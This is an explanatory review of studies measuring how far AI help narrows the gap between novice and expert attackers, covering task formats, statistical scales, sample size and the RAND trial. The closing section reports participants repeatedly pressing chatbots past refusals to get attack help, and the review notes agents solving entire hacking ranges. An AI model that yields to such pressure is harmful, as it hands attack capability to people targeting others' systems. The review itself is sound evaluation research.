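# Measuring how far AI closes the gap between novice and expert hackers

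## Novices, experts and the tasks they are tested on

Offensive security means breaking into computer systems. It includes finding a weakness in software, writing code that exploits it, and using the resulting access to reach whatever the system protects. Companies pay specialists to do this to their own networks so that they can fix the weaknesses found, while criminals and intelligence services do it without permission. The work has usually required years of practice. In the last few years, large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become available to help with it, and researchers have begun to test whether they help beginners more than experienced practitioners. If they do, giving everyone AI narrows the difference in performance between the two groups, known as the skill gap, and this narrowing is called skill compression.

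Anecdotes are limited evidence of how far AI lets a beginner do what once took a trained security researcher. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers with no formal security training at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked its Mythos Preview model to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and woke to a complete, working attack program. But engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners. To judge how much the model contributed, one would also want to see similar engineers attempt the same task without it, and a trained researcher attempt it too. That comparison requires agreed groups of people and agreed tasks, which are both harder to settle on than they may seem.

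### What attackers have to know

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its author never intended, and an exploit is the code or input used to do this. People look for vulnerabilities by reading code, feeding programs strange input and guessing where a programmer forgot a case. Often they have no readable code, because most commercial software is distributed in compiled form, as machine instructions without the original names and comments. Working out what such a program does is called reverse engineering. Analysts use a decompiler, which turns the instructions back into something like source code, and then have to work out what each piece is for.

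Reverse engineering is slow even on small programs. For *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) built two test programs of fewer than 500 lines each. With help from experienced reverse engineers, they estimated that an expert could solve them within an hour and a novice within two.

An attack rarely ends with the first machine an intruder breaks into. That machine tends to be unimportant, and the intruder's account on it tends to have few rights. The intruder then has to map the network, find passwords or further weaknesses, gain more rights and move from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. These jobs draw on somewhat different knowledge, which is one reason a person can be good at one and helpless at another.

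For decades the need for this knowledge limited the number of capable attackers, though never completely. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier contrasts two kinds of hacker. Members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Congress in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, while "script kiddies" understood little and ran tools that others had written. In his terms, a script kiddie has ability without skill. The number of potential attackers grew once such tools became widespread. But Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that script kiddies could not exploit even publicly known vulnerabilities without code from a more skilled programmer.

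Official threat assessments use the same ranking by skill. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) estimated separately how much AI would help highly capable states, organised crime groups and, at the bottom, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists with novice skills.

### Who counts as a novice

In this field, a novice is someone with little or no security training, and an expert is an experienced security practitioner. Between them are people who can program or run computer systems, some with a background in security, but who are not experts. RAND, an American research organisation, used this middle group as the upper tier in its randomised trial of AI help, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Members of that tier are called technical participants below. Because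 the trial studied people below expert level, it can show the gap between novices and technical participants, but not the gap between novices and experts, which might be much larger.

Researchers define novices and experts differently, and the easiest method is to ask participants to rate themselves. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) had 41 entrants in a university contest rate their own knowledge of the subjects it covered, then sorted them by total score into four groups: 12 with no expertise, 10 novices, 16 intermediates and 3 experts. Since 34 of the 41 were undergraduates, "expert" here probably means something closer to "strong student".

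Basque and colleagues checked their participants' self-reported expertise. The 24 self-described experts averaged six years of reverse engineering, compared with two for the 24 self-described novices. When working without AI, the experts scored 4.79 out of 8 for understanding a program, and the novices scored 3.12. The labels therefore reflect a real difference within the study. Basque and colleagues acknowledge that the labels do not place either group on any wider scale, and a novice with two years' experience already has some familiarity with the field.

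Cut-offs based on years of experience vary a great deal, although they look more objective. *Battle Ground* (2023), a small study of hacking contests, called people beginners in their first year of such contests, intermediate from one to three years and advanced after that. All ten participants came from a university's competition team, so even the beginners had already joined a team. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, applies years to tasks instead of people. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an apprentice-level task calls for less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically needs more than ten. Someone with four years of experience would be advanced on *Battle Ground*'s scale but well short of expert on AISI's.

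Other researchers test candidates before admitting them. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) used an easy test, admitting anyone who correctly answered 7 of 10 basic security questions on multiple topics, and 71 of 95 candidates passed. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, used a much harder screening process, a questionnaire followed by a practical skills test, to find people who could attack a realistic network for two days. In their first round, 83 people completed the questionnaire, 45 went on to complete the skills test, 27 passed it and 19 finished the experiment.

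*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) also compared its skills test with the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate (OSCP), a well-known qualification for people who test systems by attacking them. Certificate holders got further into the network than the others, by a margin that chance would very rarely produce. People who scored higher on the skills test also tended to get further, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.344. Its square is about 0.12, so the ranking on the test accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in the ranking on the network. Even a careful label of novice or expert is therefore only a loose guide to how one person will perform, though the true link may well be stronger, because the correlation leaves out people who failed the test and so never attacked the network.

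### Flags, attack chains and ranges

The usual task is a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF. Its designer hides a short string of text, the flag, inside a program, a file or a small web service, and contestants should be able to read it only by finding and using a weakness. They solve the challenge by submitting the flag. Contestants get a description and the necessary files, and most contests let them attempt challenges in any order, with more points for harder ones. The contest that Tang and colleagues ran had 17 challenges worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points each, on subjects including cryptography, reverse engineering, attacks on websites and the analysis of digital evidence. Contests also differ in difficulty, with picoCTF intended for school pupils, CSAW for university students and DEF CON for experts.

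The format came from teaching and competition, and researchers adopted it for three reasons. A flag is either right or wrong, so no judge has to decide whether an attack worked. The target sits on an isolated machine, so nobody gets hurt. And an organiser can give the same challenge to a beginner, an expert and an AI system, which is very hard to arrange with real break-ins. Solutions to old challenges circulate online, and AI models may have picked them up in training, so Tang and colleagues had all 17 of their challenges newly written.

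However, a person who understood nine-tenths of a program but didn't get the flag scores the same as someone who understood none of it. Basque and colleagues addressed this by asking for a written explanation of how to obtain the flag, which two researchers marked out of eight. This method captures partial understanding, but it reintroduces the human judgment that flags avoid.

A single challenge also tests a single skill. Real intrusions combine many skills, and an attack chain imitates this by linking tasks so that each one opens the way to the next. Chains are much harder than single tasks because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. If a chain has 32 independent steps and allows no second attempts, an attacker who succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time will finish the chain about 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). At 99 percent reliability, the figure is about 72 percent.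 People do retry in practice, so these figures are too low, but two people who look almost equal on separate tasks can still end up far apart on a whole operation.

A cyber range gives the chain a place to happen. It is a simulated network, built from virtual machines, that resembles the systems of a real organisation. The one that Beltz and colleagues used stood in for a small business and had 38 machines divided among departments such as finance, sales and IT, with user accounts and background traffic. Only 13 of the machines lay on the route to the valuable data. Participants did not know which, so they could waste hours in the wrong place, as real intruders do. (The project's purpose was to study how decoys mislead attackers. AI help for the attackers was not what it tested.)

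Ranges let researchers record how far somebody got, which is more informative than a pass or fail, but the steps take different amounts of work. AISI has a 32-step range called "The Last Ones", which runs from first reconnaissance to control of an entire corporate network. When an AI model completed 22 of the steps in one run, AISI estimated that this matched about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole range. The 14 hours are themselves an estimate, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives 20 hours for the same range. Claims that an AI, or a novice using one, is faster than an expert depend on such estimates.

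AISI's ranges also have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The ranges therefore don't measure an attacker's ability to stay unnoticed, which may be much of what makes a real expert dangerous.

### Three comparisons that look alike

Uplift is the difference in performance on the tasks between novices who have AI and novices who don't. RAND's trial measured it by giving AI to half of its participants at each skill level. Uplift doesn't measure how close AI brings novices to experts.

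To measure how far AI closes the gap, a study has to compare novices who have AI with experts, as Basque and colleagues did. What the comparison shows depends on whether the experts have AI as well. An assisted novice who equals an unassisted expert has reached a standard that used to require training. But experts can use AI too, and the skill gap is the difference between the two groups under the same conditions.

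Testing AI working alone against an expert is a different comparison, because no novice takes part. The expert's result serves as a human baseline for judging the AI. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) makes this comparison in reverse engineering, using the participants in Basque and colleagues' study as its human baseline. The same people's work can therefore support a claim about AI-assisted novices in one paper and a claim about AI working alone in another, and a reader who sees only the headlines could easily mistake the two for the same finding.

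An invented example shows how they differ. Novices solve 2 of 10 tasks alone and 5 with AI, experts solve 6 alone and 9 with AI, and the AI solves 7 by itself. With AI, novices more than double their score and come within one task of the unassisted experts. The AI by itself scores higher than those experts. Yet the gap between novices and experts is four tasks both with and without AI, so there is no compression, at least when the gap is counted in tasks. The AI also scores higher by itself than when novices use it, which would suggest that novices reduce its performance.

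Few studies include enough groups to show all of this at once. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes close, comparing experts, novices without AI, novices with AI and the models alone on the same tests. But it has no group of experts with AI, so it cannot show whether the skill gap has narrowed.

### Chatbots and agents

"With AI" can mean with chatbot assistance or with an AI agent. In chatbot assistance, the model answers questions and the person does the work. Basque and colleagues' participants could click on a function in their decompiler and ask for a summary, or type a question into a chat box, but they had to decide where to look and what to believe. An AI agent runs commands itself. Software around the model, called a scaffold, passes its commands to a computer and returns the output, which the model uses to plan its next step. The agent continues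 until it finds the flag or reaches its time or spending limit.

The boundary between a person using AI and an automated agent is less clear in practice. Tang and colleagues gave their contestants a chat assistant and found that they typically ran whatever it suggested and pasted the result straight back, with a median of 23 seconds between suggestion and reply. They rejected a suggested command in fewer than one percent of their responses. Someone working this way does by hand roughly what a scaffold does automatically, but more slowly.

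Even so, whether novices use a chatbot or an agent changes what a study measures. With a chatbot, the result depends on the novice's ability to describe the problem, follow instructions and notice when the answer is wrong. With an agent, the novice may only have to install the program and type a request. RAND's trial gave people the chatbots of 2025. In the 2026 retest, Sperisen and colleagues, rather than novices, gave the same challenges to an agent, using prompts with no real security knowledge in them. The retest therefore measured AI working almost alone, and what it implies about novices rests on the assumption that they could have installed the agent and typed much the same prompts.

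## How the skill gap is put into numbers

Nearly every measure of skill compression starts from four success rates. Let n₀ be the share of novices who succeed without AI and n₁ the share who succeed with it, and let e₀ and e₁ be the same shares for experts. Most of what follows also works with average scores instead of success rates.

Uplift is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, which is n₁ − n₀ for novices and e₁ − e₀ for experts. It can be negative, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the word a misnomer because some studies find that AI doesn't improve performance. They interviewed 16 researchers who run such studies, one of whom noted that programmers had autocomplete before AI assistants, so a measured gain is "always relative to something". A novice with a search engine and ready-made attack tools sets a higher baseline than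 a novice with neither.

The skill gap, the experts' rate minus the novices', is e₀ − n₀ without AI and e₁ − n₁ with it. Subtracting the second from the first gives the compression in percentage points, and rearranging the terms gives a useful identity:

(e₀ − n₀) − (e₁ − n₁) = (n₁ − n₀) − (e₁ − e₀)

On the left is the amount by which the gap narrowed. On the right is the novices' uplift minus the experts' uplift. "The gap narrowed by 13 points" and "novices gained 13 points more than experts" are therefore the same claim. In RAND's trial, for instance, Aguirre and colleagues estimated an uplift on the easiest attack chain of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, which means that the gap between those two groups narrowed by 13 points. (Their estimates for finishing a whole chain were mostly not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have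 produced them.)

### One result on three scales

A gap can be expressed in percentage points, as a ratio (the experts' success rate divided by the novices'), or as an odds ratio (the same calculation with odds in place of rates). The odds of success are the share who succeed divided by the share who fail, so a 50 percent success rate means odds of 1, and a 10 percent rate means odds of 1/9.

Take an invented example in which AI raises novices from 10 to 30 percent success and experts from 50 to 75 percent.

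| | Percentage points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' uplift | n₁ − n₀ = 20 | n₁ / n₀ = 3 | [n₁/(1−n₁)] / [n₀/(1−n₀)] ≈ 3.9 |
| Experts' uplift | e₁ − e₀ = 25 | e₁ / e₀ = 1.5 | [e₁/(1−e₁)] / [e₀/(1−e₀)] = 3 |
| Gap without AI | e₀ − n₀ = 40 | e₀ / n₀ = 5 | [e₀/(1−e₀)] / [n₀/(1−n₀)] = 9 |
| Gap with AI | e₁ − n₁ = 45 | e₁ / n₁ = 2.5 | [e₁/(1−e₁)] / [n₁/(1−n₁)] = 7 |

If AI raises novices' success rate from 10 to 30 percent and experts' from 50 to 75 percent, the gap grows by 5 points, but the ratio of expert to novice success rates halves and the odds ratio falls from 9 to 7. One researcher could publish these results as evidence that AI widens the skill gap and another as evidence that AI narrows it, and both would be arithmetically correct. The ratio favours the group that starts lower, because novices at 10 percent can triple their success rate, while experts at 50 percent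 can at most double theirs.

Statisticians call a difference in effect between groups an interaction. *Measuring and estimating interaction between exposures on dichotomous outcome of a population* (2015) defines it on each of these scales, as a difference between differences, a ratio of ratios and a ratio of odds ratios. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if skill and AI both affect success, the effect of AI must differ between novices and experts on the additive scale (points), the multiplicative scale (ratios) or both. If AI had given everyone in the example 20 points, the gap would have stayed at 40 points, but the ratio would have dropped from 5 to about 2.3. A claim that AI changed the skill gap therefore means very little unless the scale is given.

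Even the choice between counting successes and failures can reverse the answer. In the example, novices fail 1.8 times as often as experts without AI (90 percent against 50) and 2.8 times as often with it (70 against 25), so the ratio of failures grows while the ratio of successes shrinks. In *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, Shannin and Brumback (2021) found that the two ratios moved in opposite directions one time in six when the four rates were drawn at random between 0 and 1. They also proved that when both ratios move the same way, the difference in percentage points and the odds ratio do too. They recommend that researchers report both ratios, and the rates themselves if possible.

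The best scale depends on the question. For public health, *Annual Research Review* describes general agreement on the additive scale, because it tracks how many people an outcome affects. The same reasoning seems to apply to estimating how many more break-ins to expect, since a 20-percentage-point rise in the success rate among 1,000 attackers means 200 more successes. The article describes the multiplicative scale as better for studying a mechanism that works in successive stages, as an attack chain roughly does. If AI doubled everyone's chance of getting past the first stage and had no effect on later stages, novices might go from 5 to 10 percent completion and experts from 30 to 60. The gap would double from 25 to 50 percentage points even though AI had helped both groups in the same way.

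Medical researchers have had these warnings for decades and still tend to use only one scale. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* reviewed 52 articles on randomised trials and found that 45 reported differences between groups of patients on a relative scale alone. In hacking studies, it is safest to look for the four underlying rates, because the other measures can be calculated from them.

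### What to count

A study must also define success. Full completion of a task is closest to what an attacker wants, but like a flag it gives no credit for partial progress. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which includes an early test of Meta's Llama 3 405B model, shows how much that can matter. The participants were 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half, called novices, had technical backgrounds outside security. Everyone spent an hour on a simulated attack with search engines but no AI, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with the model's help.

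No novice finished either attack, so their uplift on full completion was zero. Wan and colleagues also counted the phases people completed, such as mapping the network or exploiting a weakness. With AI, novices completed 22 percent more phases and experts 6 percent fewer. Both changes are in the direction of compression, but neither was statistically significant. Everyone also did the AI session second, so the novices may have improved because of what they learned in the first hour.

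Several researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favour this kind of partial credit because it preserves information in long tasks. *Cybench* (2024), a set of CTF challenges for testing AI models, divides its challenges into subtasks for a similar purpose. On a challenge that took the fastest human team 78 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned credit for 2 of 7 subtasks, where a pass-or-fail score would have been zero. But partial credit can mislead because the steps are rarely equal. Aguirre and colleagues found the strongest novice uplift on the first questions of each chain, which they interpret as help with getting started. A partial score can therefore show the skill gap narrowing when novices have improved only on the early steps and are no more likely than before to reach the end.

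Time to solve is a natural measure of efficiency, but it can't be recorded for people who never solve the task. In the RAND trial, novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither figure was statistically significant. A more basic problem is that AI changes who finishes. For example, one novice in ten might finish without AI, in 60 minutes. With AI, that novice might take 50 minutes, and two slower novices might also finish, in 100 and 120 minutes. The average time among finishers would then rise from 60 to 90 minutes, even though AI made nobody slower.

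Wan and colleagues partly avoided this by plotting the share of phases that each group had completed within a given number of minutes, which keeps unfinished attempts in the denominator. Medical statisticians use a related measure, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups reach the outcome at a given moment, counting only those who have not reached it yet. The time limit affects all of these measures. Shannin and Brumback point out that running a study longer can change which group appears to respond more strongly. A short hacking session might end before any novice makes progress, and a very long one might let every expert finish with or without AI.

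In the reverse engineering experiment, Basque and colleagues combined quality and speed by dividing each participant's score for understanding a program by the minutes spent on it. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, or roughly two more points per hour. Basque and colleagues report the improvement as about 98 percent, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. The measure reasonably favors efficiency, but it also favors stopping early. Someone who gives up after 20 minutes with 2 points has a rate of 0.10, while someone who earns all 8 points in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.08. Two groups with the same rate can therefore differ in how much they understood by the end.

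### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that hardly anyone succeeds. This happened on RAND's harder attack chains, which almost no participant completed with or without AI. It also happened in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with 153 novices, where 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the workflow, against 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. AI might have taken some of these people from complete confusion to the second-last step without changing the completion rate, so the floor effect would hide that compression.

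A floor can also make novices appear to equal experts, because the gap is zero when both groups fail. Ratios are especially unstable near the floor. With 50 novices, one more success can raise their success rate from 2 to 4 percent, which halves the ratio of the expert rate to the novice rate. If no novice succeeds, the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, in which a group scores so close to the maximum that it has little room to improve. Suppose that experts solve 95 percent of a set of tasks without AI, and that AI raises novices from 40 to 80 percent. The experts can gain 5 points at most, so the gap has to shrink from 55 points to 20 or less. AI may have made the experts much better at harder attacks, but their scores on these tasks could not reflect that. No measure of the gap can fix this once a group reaches 100 percent,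 but below that the odds ratio helps a little because it stretches the scale near its ends. Going from 95 to 97.5 percent roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50 to 67 percent.

Ceilings have become the more pressing worry. The agent in the 2026 retest solved every one of RAND's challenges, and Sperisen and colleagues concluded that CTF exercises "may be approaching saturation". If novices and experts both used that agent on those challenges, both groups would presumably score close to 100 percent, and the measured gap would be close to zero. Researchers would still not know whether the experts could do more than the novices with the same agent against a defended network. A study can reduce both problems by including tasks over a wide range of difficulty, so that neither group scores near zero or near 100 percent on all of them. But a range that suited 2025 chatbots may be far too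 easy for 2026 agents.

### The spread inside each group

Very different changes in individual scores can raise an average by the same amount. Suppose ten novices each score 3 out of 8. If AI raises every score to 4, the average rises by one point. The average also rises by one point if AI raises two of the scores to 8 and doesn't help the other eight novices. The difference matters a great deal to someone worried about new attackers, because only in the second case has anyone become dangerous.

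People with the same skill label often differ more from each other than novices and experts differ on average. *Humans vs. Machines* ranked the 48 participants of the reverse engineering experiment by points per minute, separately for each of the two programs. On one program, the top ten averaged 6.7 points and the bottom ten 1.7, a difference of 5. The average difference between self-described experts and novices working without AI was only about 1.7 points. The two differences aren't fully comparable, because taking the two ends of a ranking guarantees a large difference and some of the 48 had AI on that program. Still, many novices must have outscored many experts.

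Cliff's delta is an established measure of this overlap. It is the probability that a randomly chosen expert scores higher than a randomly chosen novice, minus the probability that the novice scores higher. It equals 1 if every expert outscores every novice and 0 if neither group has an advantage. Basque and colleagues use it for small or irregular samples and treat values of 0.474 and above as large. Comparing its value with and without AI would show whether the two groups' scores overlap more when both have AI, which the groups' averages alone cannot show.

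### Why a difference in uplift needs more people

A study can be large enough to show that AI helps and still far too small to show whom it helps more. The statistician Andrew Gelman works through the reason in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Take N participants in four equal groups (novices and experts, with and without AI), whose scores scatter around their group's average with standard deviation σ. The overall uplift compares one half of the participants with the other half, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 2σ/√N. The difference in uplift combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the participants, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, which is twice as large. (Against the uplift of novices alone, which already uses only half the people, it is about 1.4 times as large.)

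The difference in uplift is also usually smaller than the uplift itself. If it is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, the ratio of the two is a quarter as large, so detecting the difference takes 4², or 16, times as many people. The number needed depends on how the gains are split between the groups. If one group gains 30 points and the other 10, four times as many people are enough. If one gains 40 and the other nothing, no extra people are needed, so compression is easiest to detect when AI does nothing for experts.

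In the invented example, the average uplift is 22.5 points. By these formulas, a study would need about 115 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the usual target for statistical power. Detecting the 5-point difference in uplift with the same power would take more than 9,000 participants. The median sample size was 110 among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

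RAND had 157 participants. Even if all of them had attempted the easiest chain, in four equal groups, the standard error of the difference in uplift would have been 10 to 16 percentage points for success rates of 10 to 50 percent. The observed difference of 13 points is about one standard error, and a statistically significant result needs about two. RAND reported "limited evidence" of higher uplift among novices, which is about the strongest claim the design could support.

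Small studies that do reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. Gelman considers a study with 80 percent power for the overall effect and an interaction half that size. The study has only a 10 percent chance of finding the interaction significant, and when it does, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value. If a study of a few dozen people reports that AI greatly narrows the skill gap, the estimate may therefore be exaggerated.

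Showing that AI compresses the skill gap requires a test of the difference between novices' and experts' gains. A common shortcut is to test each group separately and compare the results. Basque and colleagues found a significant improvement among novices and none among experts, but that doesn't by itself show that novices gained more. Suppose novices gain 20 points and experts 12, each with a standard error of 8. Only the novices' gain is significant, but the difference between the two gains is 8 points with a standard error of about 11, which is well within what chance would produce.

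One way to get enough participants is to pool the individual records of several studies, which *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* recommends for this kind of question. Hacking studies would first have to use comparable tasks, and so far they mostly haven't.

### When a study finds no difference from experts

Basque and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between novices with AI and experts, and they describe the novices' rate as "matching that of experts". But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the rates are equal. A test for a difference assumes that the groups are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. The smaller and noisier a study is, the more likely it is to miss a real difference between novices and experts.

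In an invented example, experts average 5 points, novices with AI average 4, and the standard error of the difference is 0.8. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from novices being 2.6 points behind to 0.6 points ahead. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a deficit of 2.5 points, which is too large to call a match.

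A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin, Δ, the largest shortfall they are willing to treat as unimportant. Let D be the tested group's true average minus the experts' true average. The test assumes that the group is worse by at least the margin (D ≤ −Δ) unless there is enough evidence that D > −Δ. To check this, researchers calculate a lower confidence bound, the observed difference minus about 1.645 standard errors, and see whether it lies above −Δ. With a margin of one point, the novices in the invented example fail because their lower bound is about −2.3. Under this test, a small study makes it harder, rather than easier, to support the claim that the group is not meaningfully worse than the experts.

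*Humans vs. Machines*, which shares several authors with the reverse engineering experiment, uses this method to compare AI agents with the best human participants. On one program, a group of leading models averaged 0.43 points below the humans. The lower bound was −0.92, just inside the one-point margin, so the models passed. On the other program, they were 1.5 points behind with a lower bound of −2.21, so they failed. Failing the test means that the data do not rule out a gap larger than the margin, but it does not prove that such a gap exists.

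The result then depends on the margin. The paper justifies a one-point margin by noting that one point is a single item on the marking scheme, which strong analysts sometimes miss. The same margin would be generous for comparing novices with experts, because a group could pass with more than half of the original 1.7-point gap remaining. Researchers need to fix the margin before they see the results, since almost any group will count as non-inferior if the margin is wide enough. The test also does not protect against floor and ceiling effects, because two groups that both score close to zero, or both close to the maximum, will pass it easily.

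## Randomized trials of AI help in attack tasks

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI. When people choose whether to use it, those who do may be keener or better with computers, and might have done better without it. Random assignment removes such differences except those that arise by chance, which shrink as the number of participants grows. Paskov and colleagues describe this as the typical design for studies of AI uplift, whose results increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI models. RAND's trial is the main example in offensive security. Two earlier studies of the same question did not assign participants randomly.

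### Early attempts, 2023 and 2024

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess how far language models could help a novice carry out an attack. Trail of Bits' specialists divided an attack into tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and getting stolen data out, and scored the models against experts on each one. The AI Safety Institute (2024) concluded that there might be "a limited number of tasks" on which the models available then could make a novice more capable or faster.

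The scores were expert judgements, and AISI had no results from people working without AI for comparison. Its example of the finding also involved disinformation rather than a break-in. A model had invented a convincing social media persona that could be used to spread false information. In its wider work on misuse, AISI noted that language models could coach a user through a problem in a way that a search engine can't, but that they were also often wrong and might leave a novice worse off. Only a test with novices could show which effect was larger.

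In a 2024 Meta study by Wan and colleagues, 62 employee volunteers attempted one attack without AI and then another with it. The attacks ran on Hack The Box, a service for practising hacking, and each had four kinds of phase, from mapping the network to gaining more rights on a machine. Novices completed more phases with AI and spent about nine minutes less on each. But Wan and colleagues noticed that the phases novices finished faster wouldn't have taken them much longer without AI. Novices also said that the model reduced their mental effort. Experts were less impressed, and one said that "the AI is as bad as I am" at these exercises.

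Because the AI session always came second, practice may have made AI look better than it was. But some second sessions ran into participants' scheduled meetings, and some participants let the model finish long answers so the observers would have the complete output, both of which would make AI look worse. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent", which seems fair for the model they tested. The study included real offensive security experts, which RAND's much better designed trial did not.

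### How RAND ran its trial

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 novice and technical participants, half of whom were given AI.

Participants worked on three attack chains of differing difficulty, each covering an operation from start to finish. The chains dealt with network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND divided each chain into a series of questions so it could see how far people got as well as whether they finished. The models, which participants used as chatbots, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on the challenges, according to Sperisen and colleagues' account of the later retest. Meta had allowed only one hour,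 so RAND's novices had more time to get confused, read up on something and try again.

RAND could randomly assign access to AI, but not skill. Within each skill group, a difference between people with and without AI is therefore evidence of AI's effect. A difference in uplift between the two groups is harder to explain, because technical participants may also have had, for example, more practice with chatbots or more patience with failure. This is a minor problem for determining which kind of attacker gains more, but a serious one for determining whether security training makes AI less useful.

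### Completing an attack

Aguirre and colleagues found that the uplift from AI in completing the chains was generally insignificant. On the easiest chain, the estimated uplift was 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains.

AI may still have helped, because a trial of this size leaves a wide range of true effects possible. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four groups had 39 people and that AI raised the novices' completion rate on the easiest chain from 20 to 38 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for their uplift would run from about −2 to 38 points. The low end would mean that AI slightly reduced the completion rate, and the high end that it nearly tripled it. If the technical participants' rate rose from 50 to 55 percent, their interval would run from about −17 to 27 points, which includes the novices' 18-point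 gain. Results like these would be consistent with AI helping novices a lot, helping both groups equally, or helping neither.

Aguirre and colleagues write, with suitable caution, that the larger estimates for novices "may be indicative" of the skill-levelling effects found in other studies. Their estimates and Meta's both point towards a smaller gap between novices and experts, but both results are weak, and practice could have produced one of them.

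The harder chains permit a firmer conclusion. Near-total failure over eight hours is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not make these attacks routine for beginners, or for technically able people below expert level. However, a floor effect hides any small uplift. If none of 39 novices with AI finishes a chain, the true completion rate for such people could still be as high as about 7 percent, which would mean many successful attackers among thousands who try. The rate could not plausibly be 30 or 40 percent.

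The conclusion applies only to the chatbots tested, the newest of which date from August 2025. In RAND's own retest the following April, an AI agent solved every challenge. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built. When a trial takes nine months from first participant to publication, its results will probably always be about models that people have stopped using.

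### Closing the gap to whom?

Because RAND tested no experts, its trial can't support the claim that AI turns beginners into experts. Experts might have completed all three chains without AI, in which case novices remained far behind on two of them. Experts might also have gained more from AI than either group, because they would recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. The only experts in these studies are Meta's, who did slightly worse with a 2024 model, which is weak evidence of how experts would have done with GPT-5.

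Even within the trial, the gap could remain large after narrowing. If technical participants had started 30 points ahead of novices on the easiest chain, the estimated gains would have left them 17 points ahead.

### Help with getting started

Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' strong gains on the first questions of each chain "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the chain.

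This seems plausible because a beginner facing an unfamiliar network doesn't know which tool to run or what its output means, and even a mediocre chatbot can explain that. Another explanation is that few novices reached the later questions, so there was little opportunity to observe AI helping with them. Those who reached them with AI may also have included weaker people who would not have got that far alone. Comparing them with the stronger few who got there unaided would make AI look less helpful at late steps than it was.

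If AI helps more people get past the first steps of an attack chain, more will also finish it, provided the extra people are as able as the others. The 18-point uplift on the easiest chain could therefore come largely from help with the first steps.

We can't tell from the trial how much of the uplift came from persistence and how much from knowledge. The difference matters outside the laboratory. A criminal who expects to be paid is already motivated, so encouragement from a chatbot may add little, but it may be the most important help for a bored teenager who would otherwise have given up after twenty minutes. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer with AI, which makes sense whichever contributed more.

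RAND estimated that AI made novices 2.2 times faster and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These estimates are weaker evidence than its completion rates because they cover only people who finished. They would be too low if AI helped slower people finish, and too high if it led struggling people to give up, for example by making bad suggestions, leaving only the faster ones.

### Refusals as a limit on measured uplift

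AI companies train their models to refuse what looks like a request for help with an attack. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. This means a fifth of the participants with AI, or roughly 16 people, repeatedly spent part of their eight hours trying to get past refusals.

RAND therefore measured the effect of AI as the companies sold it, including its tendency to refuse. This is the right measure for estimating what an ordinary customer can do with a commercial chatbot. It probably understates what the same people could do with an equally capable model that never refused, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards or uses a model without them. Excluding the participants who met refusals would not give a reliable estimate of that larger effect. The participants who asked the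 most direct questions about attacking, or who got far enough to need to, were presumably the most likely to be refused, so the remaining participants would no longer be comparable with the control group.

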